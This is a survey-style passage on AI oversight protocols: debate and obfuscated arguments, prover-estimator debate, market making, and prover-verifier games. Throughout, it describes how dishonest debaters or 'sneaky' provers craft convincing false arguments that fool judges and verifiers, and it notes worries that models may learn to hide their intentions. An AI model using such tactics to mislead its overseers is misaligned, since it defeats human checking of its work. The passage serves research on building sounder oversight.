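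The physics arguments were more worrying because they had no such giveaway. Barnes and Christiano could build obfuscated arguments for all the physics questions they were studying, and the honest arguments were also long and delicate. Two of the honest arguments, only partly written out, already had about 20 to 30 claims each. At the level the judge could assess, the sides sometimes differed only over whether a claim was practically certain or 96% likely, and the judge often had to be at least 99% sure to favour the honest side. But nobody had systematically tested whether other physicists could find the errors in the dishonest arguments, so some may have been easier to refute than they looked.

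### What unlimited computing power had hidden

Irving and colleagues derived the power of debate by assuming optimal play. An optimal player can search an argument of any size, so it always knows which step is false. The NEXP result for cross-examination depends on the same assumption. Nobody expected real debaters to have unlimited computing power, but Barnes and Christiano had hoped that a trained model's learned shortcuts would let it navigate arguments far too large to write out.

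They concluded that this had been too optimistic. If the debaters are limited to polynomial time, debate can be trusted only for claims in the class MA. These are the claims that a single prover can establish by writing out a complete proof, which the verifier checks in polynomial time using coin tosses. MA is roughly NP with a small allowance for error, so most of the gain from adding an opponent disappears.

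The loss matters because experts often know things that they cannot prove step by step to an outsider. Someone who has solved hundreds of physics problems may sense from experience which approaches will work, and be right nine times in ten. But a version of the argument that a layperson can check may be so long, and organised so differently, that the expert cannot find an error in it either. A model that has learned patterns from vast amounts of text may be in the same position.

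Irving and others had raised the general worry years before. The human trials added evidence that ordinary language gives a dishonest debater plenty of opportunities to exploit this weakness. How often this would happen between AI models remains unclear. In a 2025 discussion, Barnes thought it quite possible that the method for constructing obfuscated arguments would not work for arbitrary claims, and that the honest debaters in the trials had missed sturdier arguments based on independent lines of evidence. Irving added that later experiments had been too weak in various ways to detect the problem.

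*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (2024) explores a remedy in which Bob tests whether Alice can answer the kind of question she relies on. In the factoring example, he multiplies two primes he has chosen and gives the product to a fresh copy of Alice. If she again claims that every interval is free of factors, he reveals one of the primes to prove her wrong. This works only if Bob can make questions with a hidden answer that look just like the disputed ones. He cannot make any for some puzzles based on cryptographic hash functions, which scramble data irreversibly. Another approach, doubly-efficient debate, avoids obfuscation by requiring a debater to write out the whole argument, which is impractical when the argument is very long.

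### Prover-estimator debate

In June 2025 Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras proposed a protocol in which the opponent no longer has to find the error in the prover's argument. Alice, the prover, breaks her claim into subclaims, and Bob, the estimator, says how likely each one is to be true. Alice then has to show that one of Bob's estimates is wrong and say whether it is too high or too low. This gives her the task of locating an error, which the opponent used to fail at.

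The debate described by Brown-Cohen and colleagues runs as follows.

1. Alice answers the original question, and Bob gives a probability that the claim is true. A random draw turns his probability into a yes or a no, and Alice earns a small reward if it matches her answer.
2. Alice says whether Bob's estimate for the claim is too high, too low or about right. She then divides the claim into subclaims.
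3. Bob gives a probability for each subclaim. If these probabilities imply a different figure for the whole claim, Alice gains when she has predicted the direction correctly and loses when she has not.
4. Alice picks one subclaim, which becomes the claim for the next round.
5. In the last round Alice again names a direction, and the judge then decides whether the remaining claim is true. She gains or loses the difference between the verdict and Bob's estimate, depending on whether she named the right direction.

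The game is zero-sum, and the stakes rise each round. Bob may get away with a false estimate for a while by making his later estimates agree with it, but when he contradicts himself or the judge checks one of his estimates, he loses more than he has gained.

A single round of the 100-step argument shows why obfuscation no longer helps Alice. Bob is sure that the conclusion is false but doesn't know where the mistake is, so he gives each step a 99% chance of being true and adds that they cannot all be true. Alice must now challenge one of his estimates. If she says that 99% is too low for some step, she gains 0.01 when the step is true and loses 0.99 when it is false. The step is true 99 times in 100, so on average she gains nothing. Saying that 99% is too high reverses the gains and losses, so the average is still zero. She could gain only if she knew more than Bob about where the error is.

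Now suppose Alice is honest, her 100 steps are all true, and a dishonest Bob gives the same estimates. She says one estimate is too low, the judge confirms that step, and she gains 0.01 every time. Honesty therefore scores only 0.01 more than obfuscation. Checking one step at random would separate the two cases equally well.

The honest side does much better if the conclusion does not depend on every step. Suppose Alice offers nine true pieces of evidence, and the conclusion holds if most are true. To deny the conclusion outright, Bob must claim that at most four are true, so he has to give at least one a probability of 4/9 or lower. Alice picks that one and gains at least 5/9, or about 0.56.

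### The theorem and its conditions

Brown-Cohen and colleagues call an argument stable if small errors about the subclaims cause only limited errors about the conclusion. They measure this with a number, ρ (rho). If each of Bob's estimates is off by at most a small amount ε, the probability they imply for the conclusion is off by at most ρ times ε. ρ is 1.8 for the majority vote over nine pieces of evidence and 9 for an argument in which all nine steps must hold. The first version of the paper defined stability in a way that made its main theorem incorrect, and a July 2026 revision corrected this.

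The theorem has two parts, which correspond to completeness and soundness. In both, d is the number of times the debate divides a claim into subclaims.

- If Alice can answer every subclaim that she raises and her argument is stable, she can earn at least 1/ρ^(d+1) on average, however Bob plays and however much computing power he has.
- Whatever strategy Alice uses, Bob has one that holds her average payoff to p/ρ^(d+1) plus a small margin, where p is the share of questions she answers correctly. The more often she is wrong, the less she earns.

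Only the first part depends on stability. If an argument is unstable, an honest Alice may be unable to earn much, but a dishonest one still cannot profit. Together, the two parts imply that Alice will answer nearly all questions correctly at equilibrium if she commits to a strategy first and Bob then finds his best reply. In training, this order would mean updating Bob several times for each update to Alice.

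The guarantee is also looser than soundness in an interactive proof such as the sum-check protocol, which limits the chance of accepting any particular false claim. Prover-estimator debate limits Alice's average reward over a range of questions, so the judge can still be misled about some of them.

The theorem becomes less useful as ρ grows, because the effect of ρ compounds. With d = 4, the honest prover's guaranteed payoff is about 1/19 when ρ is 1.8, and 1/59,049 when ρ is 9. For an argument that needs all of its steps, the method therefore has no advantage over checking steps at random, and the reward for honesty soon becomes too small to provide a usable training signal.

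Some real questions have arguments of the favourable kind. Researchers who combine many medical studies often drop each study in turn to see whether the conclusion still holds, which is a rough test of stability. An argument that code works may also qualify if it rests on thorough, overlapping tests. A mathematical proof normally does not, because one false step can invalidate it. Neither does an argument that a computer network has no security holes.

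Brown-Cohen and colleagues show that an unstable argument can be made stable if enough independent evidence supports each judgement that a person has to make. Alice then relies on a majority of that evidence. But the protocol cannot check that the evidence is independent. If nine studies use the same faulty data, all nine may be wrong together, and the debate will reward the wrong conclusion. When stability comes from a majority vote, both safety and usefulness depend on someone knowing that the sources are independent. For other questions, it is hard to imagine what independent evidence would be. In the discussion of the protocol, Jacob Pfau gives the example of whether a textbook uses one particular theorem to prove another, when several valid proofs exist and the choice is partly a matter of taste.

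Another difficulty is how much computing power Bob needs. He may need only moderately more than Alice as questions get longer, but the amount he needs grows exponentially with the number of subclaims in a round, because he has to weigh every combination of true and false. Ten subclaims have 1,024 combinations, and 100 have about 10³⁰. A debate would therefore have to divide a long argument into a few subclaims at a time.

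The proof also doesn't provide a way to build Bob. It repeatedly corrects his estimates wherever Alice could distinguish them from the true answers, and ends with an estimator of limited size. But each correction requires the true answers, which would take exponential computing power to obtain. The theorem therefore shows that a suitable Bob exists, but training would have to find him some other way.

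The two players must also know roughly the same things. In the discussion below *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025), a presentation of the protocol for general readers, Irving says that a much stronger Alice could make arguments that Bob cannot defend against. Two copies of one model would come closest to meeting this condition.

Barnes praised the mathematics in the same discussion but did not think it should change many minds about how serious obfuscated arguments are. The protocol does not solve the examples from 2020. Those examples concerned honest arguments that look just like obfuscated ones, and a judge could always stay safe by ignoring both. Barnes's objection seems right for arguments that need every step. The protocol does add a precise account of which honest arguments can still win, and a way for an opponent to express justified doubt without locating the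 mistake.

### The one training attempt

Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, tried to train language models with the protocol. Both players started from Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, an open model with about a billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). They debated questions from QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about passages often several thousand words long. More capable commercial models replaced the human judge.

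Training ran for up to 100 iterations. The estimator was trained at every iteration and the prover at every fifth, to give the estimator time to adapt. Neither clearly improved. The estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%. The prover's average reward was mostly negative, and its behaviour hardly changed from the original model's. Versions with three and eight billion parameters did no better, and the larger took four days to complete 120 iterations.

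Guan and Hou conclude that the players fell into degenerate strategies, either exploiting the estimator's weaknesses or settling into uninformative play. Their measurements suggest instead that the prover learned no strategy, because it stayed almost identical to its starting point. It was updated once every five iterations, so it had only about 20 chances to learn one. In a sample debate from the three-billion-parameter version, the subclaims had little to do with the claim they were meant to support. The estimator put everything near 50%, even though it could read the passage.

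Guan and Hou also argue that the failure was structural and did not come from the models' size, but they list small models and limited computing power among the likely causes. The debates were too shallow for long obfuscated arguments to arise, and Guan and Hou did not measure obfuscation. Their estimator also learned directly from the judge models' verdicts on individual subclaims, which would be unavailable for hard questions. In the protocol, the judge rules only on the last subclaim.

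The experiment shows that the payoffs alone are not enough to teach very small models to play the game. It cannot show whether the protocol would work for models that can divide a claim sensibly and estimate probabilities better than chance. Testing that would require long arguments with deliberately hidden errors and players strong enough to build them. Guan and Hou recommend training the estimator separately first and turning to obfuscation only once learning is stable. As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a larger test of prover-estimator debate, and the larger debate training runs have used other rules.

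## Market making, a 2020 proposal with few tests

In 2020, while the OpenAI team was revising the rules of debate, the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger proposed a related method in *AI safety via market making*. One model predicts what a person will believe about a question after hearing the arguments, and another looks for arguments that would change the prediction. When no argument can change the prediction, it should match what the person would believe after hearing everything relevant.

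### How the procedure works

For a yes-or-no question, training runs as follows.

1. The predictor gives the probability that the person will answer "yes" at the end.
2. The adversary writes an argument meant to move that prediction as far as possible, in either direction.
3. The predictor reads the argument and predicts again. The models repeat these steps until the predictions settle or they reach a limit on rounds.
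4. The person reads all the arguments and gives a final probability, p*.

The adversary's reward in each round is the distance it moved the prediction. The predictor's penalty for each prediction p is −p* log p − (1 − p*) log(1 − p), which is smallest when p equals p*. After training, developers keep the predictor and discard the adversary.

Suppose the head of a clinic is deciding whether to buy a scanner and, after reading the arguments below, estimates a probability of 0.70 that it is worth buying.

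| Argument just added | Prediction | Adversary's reward | Predictor's penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.60 | – | 0.632 |
| The scanner found 95% of tumours in a trial | 0.85 | 0.25 | 0.683 |
| The trial left out patients over 60 | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.864 |
| Few of this clinic's patients are over 60 | 0.70 | 0.35 | 0.611 |
| The adversary's best remaining argument | 0.70 | 0 | 0.611 |

Training pushes all the predictions towards 0.70, including the first. A fully trained predictor would predict 0.70 at the start and not change its prediction, because it would account for each argument and the reply to it in advance.

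The name comes from prediction markets, where people trade shares that pay $1 if an event happens. If the price is $0.60, a trader who knows an argument that will raise the probability to 0.85 can buy 100 shares for $60 and expect $85 back. A stable price suggests that no trader knows of such an argument. Katja Grace had suggested a similar scheme in *How to buy a truth from a liar*, in which you pay an untrusted expert each time you change your mind. An expert who left you with the wrong answer would miss out on the payment for correcting it.

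Paul Christiano objected that Grace's expert could split the evidence into tiny pieces to collect more payments. Hubinger's answer was to make the adversary myopic, so that it would optimize only its reward in the current round and present everything that pushes in one direction at once. Hubinger thought this kind of myopia would be easier to verify than the kind debate needs, where a model may plan within one debate but not across several. This appealed to Hubinger more than any gain in accuracy.

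The method can also handle open questions by having the predictor assign probabilities to whole written answers. Hubinger expected this to test more positions than a debate, which compares only two. Cross-examination also carries over from debate, since an adversary that uses it to expose a lie in the previous round's argument earns a reward for moving the prediction back.

### The argument from adding up a list

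Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, objected in the comments that market making was weaker than debate. A judge in a debate only has to decide which of two arguments is better, but in market making the person has to reach the right conclusion from the arguments shown. Shah matched debate to the complexity class PSPACE and market making to NP.

In Shah's example, a person who can add only two numbers at a time needs the total of a long list. A debate can settle the total by repeatedly halving the list, as with the count of primes, and needs about ten rounds for a thousand numbers. Without an opponent to dispute the wrong half, the person has no reason to believe a claim about half the list, so the adversary would have to go through nearly all thousand numbers.

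Hubinger replied that the adversary could cite the predictor's own answers as evidence. Take the list 3, 5, 2, 7. The person agrees to accept only two kinds of argument:

- A list with one number in it adds up to that number.
- The predictor gives x for the first half of the list and y for the second half, and x + y = z, so the total is z.

If the predictor gives any answer other than 3 for the list containing only 3, the adversary can correct it and earn a reward. So a predictor whose answers no argument can change must be right about single numbers. It must then also give 8 for the list 3, 5, because the only acceptable argument is now 3 + 5 = 8. By the same reasoning, it must give 9 for 2, 7 and 8 + 9 = 17 for the whole list. Each doubling of the list adds one step to the proof, but the person still checks only one addition.

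### The claim to reach beyond debate

Hubinger extended this reasoning from sums to computations in general in *Alignment proposals and complexity classes* (2020). He treats the person as a polynomial-time procedure that can consult the models, which may be arbitrarily powerful. A proposal "accesses" a complexity class if the person has some strategy under which every optimal model answers every problem in the class correctly. The person may be unable to check the answers and trusts them only because the model is assumed to be optimal.

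For EXP, the problems solvable in exponential time, Hubinger breaks a computation into questions about single steps. A computation of 2¹⁰⁰ steps is too long to write out, but each step's number fits in 31 digits, so a short question can refer to any step. The computer's state at one step depends on a few facts about the step before. If the predictor is right about those facts, the only argument the person will accept leads to the right answer for the next step. The starting state is known, so the predictor must be right at every step.

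Hubinger also considered versions with pointers, which are references that let the person look up only the needed part of a text too long to read in full. These versions reach R, the class of problems that some program can solve in finite time. *Weak HCH accesses EXP*, a follow-up six days later, gives the revised ranking below. Recursive reward modelling, one of the proposals listed, uses AI assistants to help people evaluate other AI systems.

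| Class | Proposals shown to reach it |
|---|---|
| P | Imitating a person |
| PSPACE | Debate |
| EXP | Market making, amplification, recursive reward modelling |
| NEXP | Debate with cross-examination |
| R | Market making with pointers, amplification with pointers |

These are lower bounds, so a proposal might be stronger than its place suggests. Hubinger had first placed amplification and recursive reward modelling at PSPACE, but in the follow-up the proof for market making turned out to work for them as well, which made market making somewhat less distinctive. One commenter thought debate could also reach R if the debaters were assumed to answer all smaller questions correctly. Hubinger had tried a similar proof, but it failed because debate offers guarantees only for arguments short enough for the person to judge.

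### What the proofs assume

The proof about sums works because every argument refers to a shorter list. Shah pointed out that other arguments can be circular. The predictor might say that 8 − 5 is 2 because 2 + 5 is 8, and that 2 + 5 is 8 because 8 − 5 is 2. Someone who checks only that each equation follows from the other will find nothing wrong. In a debate, an opponent can point out the circle if it is short enough to show. Hubinger replied that, for anything a computer can work out, the person could in theory insist that arguments refer only to smaller questions, but Shah doubted that people could do this in practice. A question like "Should the clinic buy the scanner?" has no obvious smaller version.

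Citing the predictor is also risky early in training, when many of its answers are wrong. The adversary can quote a wrong answer, and the person will give feedback as if it were right. Even small error rates add up. If a conclusion depends on 100 answers, each with an independent 99% chance of being right, all of them are right only about 37% of the time.

Shah also doubted that training would settle on the truth even with unlimited data. Suppose 1,000 coins have been tossed and 600 came up heads. Both models have access to every result, but the person sees only the coins the adversary reveals and assumes that half of the others are heads. If the adversary reveals ten coins at random, the person's estimate goes from 500 to about 501. The predictor is trained to match the person, so it learns to predict 501 even though it has the information to get the correct answer, 600. Training gives the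 adversary no incentive to correct this, because it receives a reward of about 0.5 for each random coin and would receive nothing if the predictor were always right.

Hubinger considered this adversary insufficiently myopic, because its strategy works only through its effect on what the predictor has learned to predict. Hubinger's intended adversary would treat the predictor as fixed. But Hubinger acknowledged that ordinary training does not guarantee such myopia, and that nobody knew whether the proposed extra checks would produce it.

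Even a perfect predictor predicts only what a person would believe. Hubinger accepted that some false arguments might remain more convincing than any true reply. One commenter described an adversary that persuades the person to give an extreme answer and read no further, after which the prediction no longer changes. Others asked about questions that take much longer to settle than any in training, and compared them to asking an educated person in 1690 whether liberal democracy is a good idea. Hubinger guessed that simply scaling up current methods would produce a model that tried to deceive its users.

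In the discussion of "Alignment proposals and complexity classes", one commenter argued that if no physical machine can solve problems outside P, no machine can play the optimal strategies in these proofs, so the proofs cannot establish that a real system is safe. Hubinger agreed that real models would need guarantees that hold even when play is not optimal, and described the proofs as "something like analogies". Obfuscated arguments had exposed the same gap in the theory of debate.

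The model of the human is also unrealistic. Sorting is in P, but nobody can sort a trillion items by hand, and people can easily solve small cases of problems thought to lie outside P. A commenter found these proofs less persuasive than the one for debate, because debaters would in practice do roughly what that proof describes, narrowing a disagreement to a single point, while nobody expects a market-making system to answer questions by simulating a computer one step at a time.

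### Tests without the training

The first implementation of market making was a course project, *Demonstration of AI Safety via Market Making* (Holmes, 2024). It showed that openly available language models could play the predictor and the adversary. Its notebook left out the reinforcement learning and model updates, and Holmes did not claim to have evaluated whether the method works.

Gho, Muppavarapu and colleagues (2025), in *From Competition to Coordination*, ran a larger experiment with 16 models from the GPT, Qwen and Llama families. One copy of a model, the predictor, made a claim, explained it and gave a probability, and a second copy of the same model argued for a different probability. The exchange ended after ten judgements, or earlier if the last three probabilities lay within 0.2 of one another. The table compares the accuracy of the predictor's first and last judgements, averaged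 over each family.

| Test | GPT | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | +2.74 | +6.08 | +5.00 |
| Scruples (everyday moral dilemmas) | +1.19 | +6.05 | +1.14 |
| CommonsenseQA 2.0 (general knowledge) | +0.99 | +6.67 | +0.89 |
| ETHICS, commonsense | +1.77 | +6.05 | +0.66 |
| ETHICS, justice | −1.00 | +9.99 | −0.86 |

*Change in accuracy, in percentage points.*

The averages combine very different results from different models. The 14-billion-parameter Qwen model gained 20 points on the justice questions, while gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, lost accuracy on four of the five tests. Accuracy fell in 22 of the 80 combinations of model and test. Gho and colleagues report accuracy up to 8% higher with market making than with debate, although in some set-ups debate produced a larger gain over its own starting accuracy.

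These gains are weak evidence for Hubinger's proposal. Nobody trained either model, and the adversary tried to move the prediction only because it was prompted to. The predictor also did not have to forecast any person's final belief, so the experiment measured whether a model answers better after another copy has challenged it. Some of the improvement may have come from having several attempts, since the baseline was a single first answer. The stopping rule was also loose, since it would count predictions of 0.40, 0.50 and 0.60 as settled even though the answer had changed from "no" to "yes".

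### Information markets

*Extrapolating Volition with Recursive Information Markets* (Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh, 2026) extends market making, in theory, to decisions of any kind. Copies of a model take turns giving information to a person, who records the decision each piece would lead to. At the end, the person uses everything learned to estimate how much each piece improved the decision, subtracts its cost and gives the difference as a reward.

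Hubinger's adversary earns a reward for any movement, but here a misleading claim loses its value once a later copy corrects it. Suppose a persuasive claim raises the person's estimate from 10% to 40%, and some missing context would bring it down to 20%. A reward based only on the immediate effect would favor leaving out the context. If the reward is determined at the end, another copy can earn it by supplying the context.

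Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh prove that at equilibrium the first copy gives information that no later copy can profitably add to, and the later copies add nothing. They also show that this information may not be the most useful. For example, a patient may be choosing between two treatments, the less obvious of which is better. One cheap fact supports the better treatment, another cheap fact seems to refute the first, and answering that refutation would take a study costing 100 times the value of the right choice. The first copy predicts the refutation and does not give the supporting fact, so the patient chooses the worse treatment. As with obfuscated arguments, the correct answer loses because defending it takes too many resources. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh built a working server for a related market in information, but they did not train a model with their reward.

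### Complexity and the choice of experiments

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a training run of the full procedure, in which a predictor learns from people's final beliefs and an adversary learns to change the predictor's predictions. The topic page *Market making (AI safety technique)* on the AI Alignment Forum, the main discussion site for such proposals, is a stub that lists three posts.

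Hubinger's table places market making in a higher complexity class than plain debate, but researchers have tested debate far more. This may be because the market making proofs leave out most of what an experimenter needs, including how to keep the adversary myopic and what a person should accept as an argument when a question has no smaller version.

Ease of measurement may be a more important reason why market making has had few tests. In the podcast interview *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (AXRP, 2023), Leike, then working on alignment at OpenAI, named market making among the typical ideas for supervising stronger models. But the next step he described after ordinary human feedback was a model that writes critiques, which he called the simplest kind of assistant. Researchers can test such a model by planting a flaw in a piece of work and counting how often people find it with and without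 the model's help. It is much harder to measure what a person would believe after hearing every possible argument.

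## Prover-verifier games and legible reasoning, 2021 to 2026

In the sum-check protocol, mathematicians chose the verifier's checks and then proved that a lying prover could pass them only by luck. For most of the work that language models do, nobody knows how to write such checks. In *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games*, Anil, Zhang and colleagues (2021) asked whether a neural network could learn its own checks by playing against a second network that tries to mislead it.

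In the game, the verifier must answer a yes-or-no question. The prover, which is more powerful or can see more, sends the verifier a single message and always argues for "yes". If the verifier then gives "yes" a probability of p, the prover's penalty is −log p. The verifier's penalty is also −log p when "yes" is right, but −log(1 − p) when "no" is right.

Suppose the verifier gives "yes" a probability of 0.9. If "yes" is right, both penalties are 0.105. If "no" is right, the prover's penalty is still 0.105, but the verifier's is 2.303. The two networks' objectives therefore align when a claim is true, which encourages completeness, and conflict when it is false, which tests soundness. Because the verifier cannot question the prover, the prover's message works like a certificate for a problem in NP.

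### Which network commits first

Whether the game produces a reliable check depends on the order in which the two networks choose their strategies and learn which question they face. Anil and colleagues compared the eight possible orders.

| Order of events | What happens at equilibrium |
|---|---|
| The verifier commits before the prover and before seeing the question (two orders) | The protocol is complete and sound |
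| Both commit at once, then see the question | The protocol may be complete and sound, or the verifier may ignore the prover |
| The prover commits, then the verifier, then both see the question | The prover's messages carry no information |
| The verifier sees the question before committing (four orders) | The verifier picks the right answer to that one question and learns no way of checking |

A prover that commits first does best by sending nothing useful, because the verifier will then learn to interpret whatever it sends. If half the claims are true and the messages reveal nothing, the verifier gives every claim a probability of 0.5, and the prover's average penalty is 0.693. If the verifier can use the messages to give true claims 0.9 and false ones 0.1, the average penalty rises to 1.204. When the verifier commits first, it can choose to accept only claims it can confirm, and the prover's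 best reply is to send a valid proof whenever one exists.

In one experiment, the networks received images made of 10 by 10 red and blue squares, each image containing a small plus sign. The verifier had to say whether the plus was a particular colour, but it could examine only part of the image and relied on the prover to direct it there. After training, the prover sent the position of the plus if it had that colour. Otherwise it sent the position of the most convincing patch it could find, and the verifier examined the patch and rejected the claim that the plus had that colour.

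To test the verifier's soundness, Anil and colleagues froze it and kept training the prover against it. They also searched for messages that would fool it. High accuracy during the original training would have been weak evidence of soundness, since the verifier might only have learned to recognise some habit of that particular prover. In these tests, the verifier still accepted every true claim. It rejected all the false claims from the retrained prover and 99% of those in the message search. Another verifier, trained with a prover that only tried to help, rejected no false claims.

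These networks learned to look where the prover points, a check that any person could have specified. Anil and colleagues deferred harder problems, for which nobody yet knows a good check. They also acknowledged that their search might have missed some false proofs.

### School mathematics at OpenAI

Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI applied the game to language models in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (2024). They wanted written solutions to be legible, meaning that a weaker checker can easily tell whether a solution is right.

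The first experiment left out training for legibility and rewarded a model only for reaching the right final answer to grade-school word problems, as in RLVR. The model's accuracy rose, but its solutions grew longer, worked through each problem in several ways, and eventually became largely unintelligible, though the final answers were still correct.

The game used models from the GPT-4 family. In the main run, the verifier had about a thousandth of the prover's pretraining compute, the computation used to train a model on its initial body of text. Both models had light training on mathematical writing. A single prover model played two roles, depending on its prompt. The "helpful" prover had to write correct solutions that convinced the verifier, and the "sneaky" prover had to write convincing wrong ones. Each round had two phases.

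1. The verifier learned to score correct solutions above incorrect ones. Its examples came from the original prover and the provers of earlier rounds, with equal numbers of correct and incorrect solutions.
2. The prover wrote solutions in both roles. A program compared the final answers with the known ones, the verifier scored the solutions, and reinforcement learning updated the prover.

Both models were then reset to their starting state, and the new solutions were added to the verifier's training examples for the next round. The verifier and prover trained on separate halves of the problems.

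### The helpful and sneaky rewards

The reward depends on V′, the verifier's score for a solution minus the average score of the prover's other attempts at the same problem in the same role, itself included. If V′ is zero or less, the reward is −1. Otherwise it is

R = (2c − 1)(2h − 1)V′,

where c is 1 for a correct solution and 0 for an incorrect one, and h is 1 for the helpful role and 0 for the sneaky role. The table gives some examples.

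| Solution | Helpful prover's reward | Sneaky prover's reward |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, V′ = 0.6 | +0.6 | −0.6 |
| Incorrect, V′ = 0.6 | −0.6 | +0.6 |
| Correct or incorrect, V′ = −0.2 | −1 | −1 |

The helpful prover thus gets a lower reward for a correct but unconvincing solution than for a fairly convincing wrong one. This departs from the theory, in which Kirchner and colleagues had proved that their game has the right equilibria if a solution that fits its role always gets a higher reward than one that does not. They also tried a reward closer to that condition, which gave the verifier's score to a solution that fitted the role and −2 to any other, but it worked less well. According to them, the helpful and sneaky solutions soon differed so much in style that the verifier could judge by style and ignore the mathematics. Even a very small classifier could tell the two kinds apart throughout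 training with this reward, but it did little better than guessing in the last round with the reward they adopted.

Training for soundness relies on a sneaky prover, which looks for false solutions that the current verifier accepts. The next verifier learns to reject them. But the verifier trains only on the false solutions that this one prover finds in a limited number of steps. Kirchner and colleagues therefore narrowed their definition of soundness to cover only provers of the same kind as the helpful one, and they could test for even this narrower soundness with only a few attacks.

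The method also needs known answers, both to decide which convincing solutions to reward in each role and to label the verifier's examples. In debate training, by contrast, the judge's verdict can supply the reward on questions that nobody has answered. A prover-verifier game could help with such questions only if the habits learned on solved problems carried over to unsolved ones. Kirchner and colleagues hoped they would, but trained on one set of problems and did not test this.

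### How robust the verifier became

As the rounds went on, the sneaky prover needed more and more training steps to find wrong solutions that scored as well as the helpful prover's correct ones. This could have been a side effect of using one model for both roles, so Kirchner and colleagues also trained separate attackers with three different rewards. After the first round, none of these attackers managed within 8,000 steps to beat a verifier with a hundredth of the prover's compute. Two of the three types of attacker could beat a verifier with a thousandth of the compute until the fifth and last round of the test.

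The solutions that did fool the verifier became more subtle. An early one, about how many glasses of lemonade a man has left, includes speculation that relatives may have pressured him into selling it. In a later one, two flatmates must paint 1,150 square feet with paint that costs $50 a gallon and covers 400 square feet. The solution is orderly and nearly all correct, but it gives 1,150 ÷ 400 as 3.25 instead of 2.875, so the flatmates buy four gallons instead of three and pay $100 each instead of $75.

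The verifier's size mattered a great deal. When the verifier had a ten-thousandth of the prover's compute, training became unstable and the prover wrote repetitive nonsense. A verifier as large as the prover did not become more robust from round to round, perhaps because the sneaky prover could anticipate the mistakes of a similar model. Kirchner and colleagues could not rule out that badly chosen training settings caused either problem. But if the game does fail when the verifier is very weak, that seriously limits a method meant to supervise models far more capable than their checkers.

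### Human checkers with 45 seconds

The verifier stood in for people, so Kirchner and colleagues tested whether solutions written for a small model were also easier for people to check. They gave 75 paid raters 45 seconds per solution to decide whether it was valid, without scratch paper or a calculator. Each rater saw equal numbers of correct and incorrect solutions. The study collected 15,983 judgements and excluded four raters who did no better than chance.

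According to OpenAI's 2024 summary of the work, *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs*, raters made nearly twice as many errors on solutions from the model trained only for correctness as on less heavily optimised solutions. They also took longer to reach a correct verdict. Raters judged the helpful prover's solutions more accurately and quickly as the rounds progressed. By the end, its solutions were as easy to judge as those of the model before training, and far more of them were correct.

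This is good evidence that the game can prevent the loss of legibility that comes from training for correctness alone, but the game did not make solutions more legible than they were at the start. The raters in this study saw no solutions from the sneaky prover, so their results provide little evidence about whether people can resist deliberate deception.

Evidence on deception comes from an earlier pilot with ten raters and a one-minute limit. The raters' accuracy on the sneaky prover's solutions fell over the rounds, but they saw the rounds in order over a month, and Kirchner and colleagues suspect that practice or fatigue affected the results. The pilot also tested a version of the game without roles, where the prover tried to maximise the verifier's score. That version made the verifier somewhat more robust, but the raters' accuracy did not clearly change.

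### The legibility tax

A model's legibility tax is the accuracy it loses by being trained to produce checkable answers. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) puts the accuracy of OpenAI's legible model at 60% and that of its correctness-only model at 80%, a tax of 20 percentage points. OpenAI reported that the legible model gained half as much accuracy from training as the correctness-only model, which, combined with Kim and Lee's figures, implies that both started at about 40%.

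Kirchner and colleagues thought their experiment might overstate the legibility tax. The model had to find the answer and justify it in the same text, so pressure to be clear also constrained its reasoning. They suggested letting one model reason freely and training a second to turn the result into a readable justification. This would also avoid pressure on the reasoning itself, because they feared such pressure might teach a model to hide its intentions.

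In 2026, Kim and Lee trained a "solver" only to get the right answer and then kept it fixed. A "translator" had to rewrite the solver's work so that a weaker verifier could check it, without changing the final answer. The translator also had a sneaky role, in which it saw the correct answer and had to argue for a wrong one. As before, the verifier learned to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones.

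For each problem and role, the translator wrote four versions. The reward uses v′, the verifier's score for a version after subtracting the average of the four scores and dividing by their standard deviation.

| Version | Reward |
|---|---|
| Faithful role, answer differs from the solver's | −2 |
| Sneaky role, answer is correct | −2 |
| Answer fits the role, but v′ is zero or less | −2 |
| Sneaky role, answer is wrong, v′ is positive | v′ |
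| Faithful role, answer matches a correct solver, v′ is positive | v′ |
| Faithful role, answer matches a wrong solver, v′ is positive | −v′ |

The last case is meant to discourage the translator from making the solver's mistakes convincing. But with only four versions, v′ is always less than 2, so a convincing version of a wrong answer receives a smaller penalty than an unconvincing one. A version that scores just above average receives the smallest penalty. The reward therefore does little to train the translator to make the solver's errors easy to spot.

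The solver and translator were based on Llama-2-7b-chat, a 2023 model with seven billion parameters, and the verifier was based on a model with 1.5 billion. Kim and Lee tested them on 1,024 grade-school problems.

| Model | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Before training | 9.6% |
| Solver trained only for correctness | 57.0% |
| Solver with translator | 56.9% |
| Ordinary prover-verifier game | 22.3% |

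The tax almost disappears in these figures, but the translator kept the solver's answer 99.8% of the time, so its accuracy had to be close to the solver's. Kim and Lee did not run a human study, which was needed to test whether people find the translations easier to check. They report that the translations generally became shorter and better structured, and that the sneaky translator needed more steps to fool the verifier in the second round than in the first.

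The comparison with the ordinary game may also be unfair, because the prover in that game had to write its checkable solution without reasoning first. Kim and Lee acknowledge that this could be another main cause of the prover's low score. Separating solving from translating is still a sensible response to the tax, but the reader then checks a translation, which may be a sound argument for the answer without revealing how the solver reached it.

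### Learned protocols with a stricter aim

Training against a sneaky prover reduces the number of tricks that work but doesn't prove that none are left. In *Neural Interactive Proofs*, Hammond and Adam-Day (2024) tried to recover more of the original guarantee while still letting the verifier learn. They showed that the equilibria found by Anil and colleagues match sound protocols only under narrow assumptions, such as that the prover never acts at random. Without these assumptions, a protocol can be sound without being an equilibrium of the game, or an equilibrium without being sound.

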